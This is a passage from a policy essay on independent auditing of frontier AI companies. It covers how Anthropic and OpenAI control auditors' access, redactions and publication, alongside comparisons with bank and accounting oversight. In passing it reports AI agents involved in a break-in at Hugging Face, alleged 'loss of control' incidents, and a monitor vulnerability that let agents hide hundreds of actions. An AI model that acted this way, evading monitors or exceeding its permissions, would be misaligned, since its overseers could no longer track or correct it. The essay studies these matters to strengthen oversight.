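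OpenAI has argued for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. A company's praise for its own auditor is poor evidence that the auditor is independent. OpenAI might value expert tests, or it might prefer a friendly technical agency to security officials who could delay its models. Still, its support suggests that developers can find government testing useful even when it exposes faults.

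### Public tests by private partners

CAISI's partners can still publish. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with CAISI under a joint research agreement. The test has 600 chemistry questions that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a request might be dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject, and that Scale's policy chief wants the government to analyse the results and make any decisions.

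The project published a critical finding. It also shows how an underfunded public auditor comes to rely on private firms, which have their own ties to AI developers, such as Meta's stake in Scale. Government scientists could reduce the problem by checking the questions and the scoring, if CAISI had enough chemists to do it.

### What a law could protect

Some members of Congress have drafted legislation to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. That would make it harder to abolish, but a recent case at the Pentagon suggests that a legal basis might not be enough to protect its work. The law requires the Pentagon's independent office for testing new weapons to post its annual reports online. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the defence secretary ordered cuts that removed about 74 per cent of the office's staff and nearly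 80 per cent of its budget. In 2026 the office took its reports off the public web, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them.

An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That risk may be real, although much of the material had been public for years. Two members of Congress noticed that the reports were gone and wrote to the defence secretary to demand an explanation, but they could do little more at first. The law required the office to publish, but it had not stopped the secretary from cutting the office's staff and funding.

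## Control over access and publication

An auditor can refuse a developer's money, belong to no company or government with a stake in the result, and still depend on the developer for everything she examines. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it can't read the training records of an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. The developer may also choose the auditor, help decide the question, approve the interviewees, set the length of the visit and edit the published text.

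Together, these restrictions can keep a serious fault from readers, even though each may look mild by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a serious fault. There is a 60 per cent chance that the fault falls within the agreed question, an 80 per cent chance that the auditor's files contain signs of it, a 70 per cent chance that she has time to find it, and an 80 per cent chance that her account of it survives the developer's editing. If these chances are independent, readers learn of the fault only 27 per cent of the time. A more honest auditor would do no better, because none of these chances depends on her honesty. Taking away the developer's power to edit would raise the figure only to 34 per cent.

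Developers and evaluators argued over these restrictions in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day.

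### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and almost as much access as an employee.

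SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Until then, readers can learn little from SecureBio's silence on any subject, because they can't tell whether SecureBio found nothing or Anthropic withheld approval.

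METR was the only evaluator in the third tier in October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Its six staff can use internal tools and systems roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with the six as they would with alignment colleagues. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

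METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, meaning how the company builds them. An accountant would be familiar with the first two exclusions. The third could matter more for safety, for example if a new design made a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. METR might then notice the effect in the model's behaviour but be unable to explain it.

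### OpenAI's four pilots

In the agreements it signed with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, OpenAI agreed on a question with each assessor and granted the access it thought the question required, whereas Anthropic opened most of its systems to METR and listed exceptions. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which are the most detailed of the four OpenAI agreements.

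| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developer |
| Files | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see, with three exceptions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Grounds for withholding files | Customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | Technical infeasibility, security risks, protection of intellectual property |
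| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | OpenAI approves the contacts, and Apollo can ask for more |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| What the auditor can tell readers | That it disagrees with a redaction, and why | How a redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are worth testing, because an auditor could seriously weaken OpenAI's case by refuting any of them. But OpenAI has broad grounds for withholding evidence, since almost anything inside an AI company is intellectual property of some kind.

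METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. It covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour). METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote, quoted by TheZvi, that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed.

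The most serious gap may be that the agreements leave out incidents. California sued OpenAI the same week, and ITPro reports that the state attorney general claims the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may be able to rebut that claim in court, but an outside body with access to the incident records could have told the public something about it without a lawsuit. None of the four agreements provides for this. TheZvi points out that they also don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Checking this was the first job in Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators.

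Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. That work would include how test results influence decisions to release a model, which bears much more directly on the company's conduct.

OpenAI's critics compare all this with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read staff messages on Slack. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's programme lead, responds that the company is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. A company spokesperson adds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that OpenAI expects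 to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Both sides describe the terms accurately. The assessors will see unreleased models and source code that no outsider could otherwise examine. But they will not have employee-like access in any ordinary sense, because an employee can ask a colleague a question without first checking whether that colleague is on a list. Access to Slack matters for a similar reason: assessors can request only documents they know exist, and newcomers to a company often learn what to ask for from people's casual complaints.

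### Redaction and veto

Mother Jones fairly objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what its assessors investigate, but this does not mean that OpenAI can veto whatever they find. A developer with a right to redact, rather than a veto, can remove information from a report but cannot stop its publication. Readers may not know that anything was removed.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors miss one type of sabotage. OpenAI could not have the finding removed for being embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to redact its description of the gap, because an attacker might exploit the weakness. Readers would then know that the gap exists but not how serious it is. Because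 of the word "simply", OpenAI could also argue that an unfavourable detail is confidential.

The limit on Transluce is closer to a veto. TheZvi writes that Transluce will be unable to share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders can't test those models, so this rule withholds the results that would add most to public knowledge.

Some developers have also held an actual veto over publication, and METR has worked under one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block the whole review or redact any part of it. They began the work before Anthropic announced its new tiers, and based the review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication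 review. There is no reason to doubt this, since a false statement would require METR to lie outright. But a veto can influence a writer before she shares a draft, and if a developer had ever used one, readers might not find out, because the report might never have been published.

METR published work under three different sets of terms within about two weeks that autumn, while its staff began work at Anthropic under a fourth.

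| Work | What the developer could remove | What METR could tell readers about removals |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on OpenAI's monitoring, published 22 October | Sensitive information, from a summary that was already broad | Nothing, unless OpenAI agreed |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, 20 October | Any part, or the whole review | That there were none |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, 5 November | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had used its right, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
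| Embedded work at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Narrowly defined categories | That METR disputes a redaction |

In the pilot at OpenAI, the company received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad account of several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood told readers that they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Readers therefore know that they are relying on the company's word about the fixes. They can't tell where the redactions leave them relying on it, because METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose the redactions.

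An undisclosed redaction does more harm than a disclosed one of the same size. A reader who sees that a page is missing can lower her confidence in the conclusion, or ask the developer why it removed the page. If she doesn't know a page is missing, she assumes the remaining pages contain all the evidence.

### What employees can tell an auditor

Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks in August. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If Apollo has no access to the logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

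The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and an auditor who published gossip would deserve little trust. A careful auditor would look for a second source anyway, but that source may be a file that OpenAI controls. Readers can learn very little from the company's refusal to attest, since the engineer might have been wrong or might have been right about a damaging fact.

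Apollo's contacts are limited too. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to pass on a warning quietly, because the assessors would need to know whom to ask for. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety directors who could take an inspector aside, which an unapproved employee can't do if the assessors have to involve OpenAI first.

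OpenAI's employees also have a recent reason for caution. In October, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni and two other safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information with outsiders. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. They have criticised the November terms, which they say make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants and retreat from Altman's promise. TheZvi doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but sees them as another case of OpenAI limiting what outside safety collaborators can learn.

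Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI needed to let outsiders in at all, and the same rule may have shielded the company from scrutiny. Either way, the next engineer who meets an assessor has to guess which remark could get her fired, and it is safest to say little. To prevent this, a developer could tell its staff in writing what they may share with an auditor. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues partly does this, though an employee might still want to know what would happen if she said too much.

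### Six days on site

An auditor with excellent access may not have time to use it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That gave them at most 18 working days among the three of them. If each read 300 pages a day, they would get through at most 5,400 pages and have no time left for interviews.

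They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. Mother Jones quotes them admitting that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details, or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said he had no good way to understand what a group of AI agents is doing when they work together.

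The investigators' use of AI agents to read the logs casts less doubt on what the inquiry found than on whether it missed anything. If an agent reports that a log contains a particular message, a person can open the log and check, but if it reports that nothing else in the log matters, she has to read the whole log or trust the agent. The investigators disclosed both the short visit and the delegation, so readers could discount the report accordingly. More days would have helped, but three people could not have read all the material in any realistic amount of time. An auditor who delegates to AI should at least avoid relying only on the audited company's own models, since she may be looking for faults in those same models.

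Auditors can also have too few people on longer visits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's team at Anthropic will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, though he still prefers the arrangement to having none. Six people can audit a well-chosen part of the company if they choose the part themselves and state what they left out.

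### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's study of Anthropic's research is the fullest test so far of how redaction affects an audit. Anthropic had set a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promises particular safety measures as its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when Anthropic's progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

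In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR examined the claim from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, detailed data on training and computing power, internal surveys and headcounts. It interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive, and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share with METR.

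METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. It attributes around 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls this figure very uncertain. It found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

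METR also compared these findings with what Anthropic had told the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report, METR wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

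A developer's public statement can mislead even when it is true. Anthropic's public report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, METR got 1.97 when it worked from the company's private numbers. The estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value was above or below 2. Only someone with access to the private numbers could have noticed this, because readers of the public report could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97.

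METR's access allowed it to find an error of emphasis in a safety document, which it then published. This was METR's second critical finding on the subject in six months. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded survey of staff. METR had no employee-like access then and worked with what Anthropic chose to share. An auditor with restricted access can still notice a bad argument, but METR needed the deeper access it had in the autumn to show what the better evidence was.

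#### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version, says Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration. The unreleased models appear only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that Anthropic gave METR these codenames in place of its internal ones.

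ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, giving the company's reasons for the redactions. He wrote that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions.

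This is a respectable reason. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, a safety assessment shouldn't teach other companies how to speed up. But the reason applies to nearly all the evidence that could settle the question. Evidence that explains an acceleration is also useful to anyone who wants one, so the more informative the evidence is, the stronger Anthropic's case for removing it. Removing it also serves the company's commercial interest, and readers can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision. An expert who was bound to secrecy and had no stake in Anthropic could check the hidden pages without helping a rival, and TheZvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

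Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concedes the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Suppose two readers start with even odds that progress has doubled, and the published evidence is twice as likely if it has than if it has not. That evidence raises both their estimates to 67 per cent. METR then tells them that the hidden evidence points the same way. The reader who thinks METR reads such evidence correctly four times out of five raises her estimate to 89 per cent, while the one who thinks it does so three times out of five raises hers to 75 per cent. The difference comes entirely from their prior trust in METR, and neither can resolve it by studying the assessment more closely.

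The redactions have also distorted the debate among experts. Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that one unusually large training run caused a one-time jump in the test scores. Allowing for that, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic had left in. Ord may be right about the scores and METR may still be right in its conclusion, but critics can't examine the redacted evidence and METR isn't allowed to use it in response.

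There are some reasons to trust METR here. It concluded that there was a substantial acceleration, which its team had not expected to find. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which would have supported METR's conclusion, but METR called these answers very weak evidence.

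However, the finding did not severely test Anthropic's tolerance, because it could contradict the company's safety document and still help its share price. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may be pleased to hear that its technology is improving twice as fast as before. The assessment therefore gives little idea of how Anthropic would handle a finding that both contradicted its safety document and worried investors, such as proof that thieves could easily copy its best model.

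The study also did not test the new third-tier terms. McCandlish said it began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Under the October terms, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, and "anything that could help another developer" does not clearly fall into any of them. If METR's embedded team writes about the same subject, either Anthropic will have to allow more of the evidence to be published, or Anthropic and METR will have to argue in public about what counts as architecture.

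In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a later filing, which Rodriguez describes, it said that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current speed and what it expects of its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications. METR's assessment may or may not have prompted this change. Anthropic now accepts the substance of METR's conclusion, but the public still cannot read the best evidence for it.

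### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Those examiners do work inside the bank for long periods, with access to its staff and records. But the comparison is partly misleading, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The law gives bank examiners their access, the bank doesn't choose them, and their regulator can fine the bank or restrict its business.

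Even with those powers, examiners can become too gentle. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim reported that they had been too deferential to the banks and that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors. Many examiners thought that a friendly manner would get them more information. One person he interviewed said they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

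The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011, partly in response to such criticism, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. It fired her after seven months. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had fired her for poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit before trial, so no court has decided whose account is correct.

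Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists at ProPublica and *This American Life* released excerpts in 2014. In one, after examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal with a Spanish bank, a fellow examiner suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions were not a criticism, so that it would not be discouraged from disclosing such things in future. The excerpts are a small selection from recordings made by one party to a dispute, but this remark needs little context. The examiner had a legal right to the information, yet still worried that Goldman might stop volunteering it.

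The remark resembles METR's explanation that it needs good working relationships with developers, except that METR has no legal right to rely on. Beim's interviewee thought capture can begin in three weeks. That was one person's impression, but if it is correct, OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are long enough for capture to begin.

By Segarra's account, the pressure to soften her finding came from her own managers, who had to keep dealing with the bank after she had moved on. No contract with a developer would remove this kind of pressure at an AI evaluator, where managers might be negotiating next year's access while a junior colleague writes up this year's findings. Letting that colleague record a dissent in the published report would give readers a chance to notice the pressure.

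METR can publish more about its reviews than bank examiners can about theirs. Examiners' findings about a bank are normally confidential, and the public heard about the Goldman dispute only because Segarra had made recordings. Beim's report also stayed private until a commission of inquiry into the crisis released it. METR can tell readers what it examined, what Anthropic withheld and which redactions it disputes, and critics can object if they think it has been too lenient while its staff are still at Anthropic.

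## Rules meant to secure independence

METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could withdraw that agreement. Audits in older industries depend less on the audited company's goodwill. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limits what else an auditor may sell to a client, how long one person may lead the audit and how soon that person may join the client's management. Lawmakers and researchers now propose similar rules for AI. Most of these proposals address only one tie between auditor and developer.

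### Disclosure

Requiring auditors to disclose their ties is easy, but it doesn't remove the ties. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigators spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Disclosing this lets readers ask whether METR could have afforded the work without the credits, and whether the model might miss faults it shares with the one in the attack.

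Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in their 2005 paper *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants in their experiment saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, then guessed its value with suggestions from advisers who had examined it up close. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate, others when it was high. Advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated the value, and did so more when participants knew how they were paid. Participants discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than when the conflict was not disclosed.

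Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice may exaggerate it to compensate, and one who has warned them of her conflict of interest may feel free to mislead them. Suppose the true risk that a safeguard fails is 10 per cent, and an auditor with an undisclosed contract puts it at 8. If disclosing the contract leads her to put it at 5, a reader who adds 2 points to correct for bias arrives at 7, which is further from the truth than the original 8.

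The advisers in the experiment had no reputation to protect and faced no penalty, so professional auditors may not behave the same way. Disclosure can also lead people to avoid conflicts of interest in the first place. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, more of them refused it if they would have to disclose it. An AI evaluator who must publish her contract might likewise refuse an embarrassing clause while negotiating with the developer. That benefit would not depend on how readers later interpreted the contract.

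### Limits on fees and other business

Sarbanes-Oxley bars the auditors of listed American companies from selling them certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The ban removes income that an auditor could lose by offending her client, but she can still lose the audit fee. Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much income from other services affects auditors' independence. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew reported the next year that this result depended on how the researchers measured manipulation. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link in 2002 between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail.

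The better argument for the ban is that nobody should audit her own work, which holds regardless of what effect the fees have. California's AB 1405, a law on AI auditors signed in September 2026, bars a registered auditor from evaluating a system or control that she "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). But the law also requires her to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each fault she finds. She could avoid reviewing her own design the following year by stating what the repair must achieve and leaving the design to the engineers.

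Accountants also limit how much of their income may come from one client. Under their international code of ethics, an accounting firm that gets more than 15 per cent of its fees from one listed company for two years running must have someone outside the firm review the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client. AI evaluators would struggle to comply because they have only a handful of companies to audit, while accountants have thousands. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get nearly 17 per cent from each, so it would need a seventh client of the same size, or donors, to stay within the limit.

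### Shares and jobs

Illinois has the clearest rule on ownership. Its law SB 315 requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028 and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, forbids a developer to retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That would presumably prevent Goodfire from auditing Anthropic if Anthropic still owns shares in it. It is less clear whether the rule covers an auditor whose parent company has invested in the developer, as Nvidia said it would in Anthropic, because the investment isn't the auditor's own. The rule doesn't cover an auditor's shares in the developer's competitors.

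AB 1405 also bars individuals from seeking or accepting work with a company while they take part in its audit. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that provision, so an auditor may start job talks with the company once the audit is over.

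Making auditors wait a year before joining a developer could have reduced, but not removed, the temptation that led the rating analysts to inflate ratings before they changed jobs. It might also have discouraged talented people from working for an evaluator, since it would temporarily shut them out of the field's largest employers. California instead banned only job negotiations during the audit, which should at least stop an auditor from discussing her salary and her findings with a developer at the same time.

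### Rotation

Rotation rules limit how long the same auditor may serve a client. They reduce familiarity between the two, and a new auditor may notice things the previous one had stopped questioning. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead auditor to hand over after five years, while the European Union requires both the lead auditor and the audit firm to rotate.

The evidence for changing the audit partner is stronger than the evidence for changing the audit firm. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors required more corrections to a company's accounts in the departing partner's last year and in her successor's first. The departing partner perhaps expected someone to check her work. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since the 1970s. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new firms there spent more hours on the audit at first, yet the quality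 of reported earnings was lower in the first three years. Gujarat limited each audit firm to three years with a plant, but plants still got false reports because each new auditor depended on the plant as the last one had.

Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors who work with a single AI company. If a team needs three months to learn a developer's internal systems, a team replaced every year spends a quarter of its time learning them, and one replaced every three years spends a twelfth. The developer would also have to trust a new set of outsiders with its secrets each time. Because so few organisations are qualified, it would be less disruptive to replace one or two people at a time within a team, so that some members always know the developer's systems.

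### Who chooses and who pays

The experiment in Gujarat supports taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company, though it changed several other things at once. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert group appointed by the governor recommended in November 2026 that California consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer hire them. The article quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Assignment by the state should reduce that pressure, provided developers can't give unwelcome auditors less to examine.

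A regulator that chooses auditors needs enough of them to choose from. Most English local councils use a scheme in which an outside body appoints their auditor and sets the fee. Only 5 of the 467 public bodies in the scheme received their audit opinions by the deadline for the 2022–23 accounts. The delays don't show that central appointment was a mistake, since staff shortages and changes in accounting and auditing requirements contributed to them, but central appointment didn't fix the shortage of auditors.

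The government may also have reasons to favour or punish a developer. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified ones would stop officials from assigning a hostile auditor to a company they dislike, although they could still influence who gets onto the list.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest paying assessors from a central fund, to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its investment in developing general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million a year per company. An independent nonprofit would administer the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment.

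But a fund that depends on voluntary contributions can run short. If three of six equal contributors left after a harsh report, the fund would lose half its money, and its administrators would know this in advance. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial money. A levy set by law would be safer. Even then, the fund would control only money, and developers could still refuse access or remove pages.

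The California group also recommended a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to support a public computing service. This would raise money from large developers but also make each audit more expensive. If audits were voluntary, a surcharge of 10 per cent would presumably lead some developers to buy fewer or shorter ones. A levy on revenue or computing power would not discourage auditing in this way.

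### Checking the auditors

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats part of the work, make a false report riskier whatever the motive, so they apply to every kind of tie. They must be frequent enough, and the penalty large enough, to outweigh the gain from a false report. The auditor in the earlier example would lose an expected $150,000 by writing a critical report. If a second team repeats one audit in five and would notice a concealed fault 80 per cent of the time, her chance of exposure is 16 per cent, so the penalty has to exceed about $940,000. By comparison, the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

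An oversight body can examine the auditors themselves. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects a selection of their audits and can punish the auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year. Levies on listed companies and brokers fund it, so it doesn't need the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

Some of the best evidence that inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board help comes from comparing countries that allowed them with countries that refused. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies with shares listed in the United States. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections warned more often that a company might fail and reported more weaknesses in its controls than auditors elsewhere. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups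 of countries differ in other ways, but this comparison is more informative than one between American audits before and after 2002, when the law changed many things at once.

The PCAOB has had trouble with its own staff's ties to an audit firm. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired some PCAOB staff and through them obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. One person who leaked information still worked for the board and hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Similarly, an AI evaluator that knew which of its reports a second team would repeat could do those carefully and neglect the rest. Politicians can also threaten an overseer. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

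California is building a weaker version. Under AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency will keep a public registry of AI auditors, receive reports of misconduct and be able to remove offenders, but the law does not provide for routine inspections. A system that relies on complaints is better at catching harsh auditors than lenient ones, because developers have no reason to complain about a lenient report and outsiders have not seen the evidence. An auditor's own employees are the most likely to complain about leniency, and the law sensibly forbids auditors from silencing or punishing staff who report them.

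### Access and publication

None of these rules guarantees that an auditor will see the right files or that readers will see the auditor's conclusions. A legal right of access does more to help the auditor see the right files. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the Illinois bill required developers to give auditors access to reasonably necessary material. Lawyers will argue over what is "reasonably necessary", but the auditor would have a legal right to access, whereas Apollo's access to OpenAI's files depends on what OpenAI agreed to.

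An opinion article in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise settle disputes over redactions by deciding what to keep out of the public version. That version would still include the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and a note of any serious disagreement. The article's writer is a start-up investor with no obvious stake in the matter. The proposal would suit cases like METR's November assessment. The reviewer would need as much protection from the developer as the auditor does, because she would take over the developer's power to edit the report.

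In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to rely on evaluators with full editorial control and to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Using several groups reduces the effect of any one group's ties, including ties to a government. If two auditors each have a 30 per cent chance of suppressing a finding, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both suppress it is 9 per cent. A second auditor doesn't help, however, if the developer can remove the finding from both reports.

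### What current rules require

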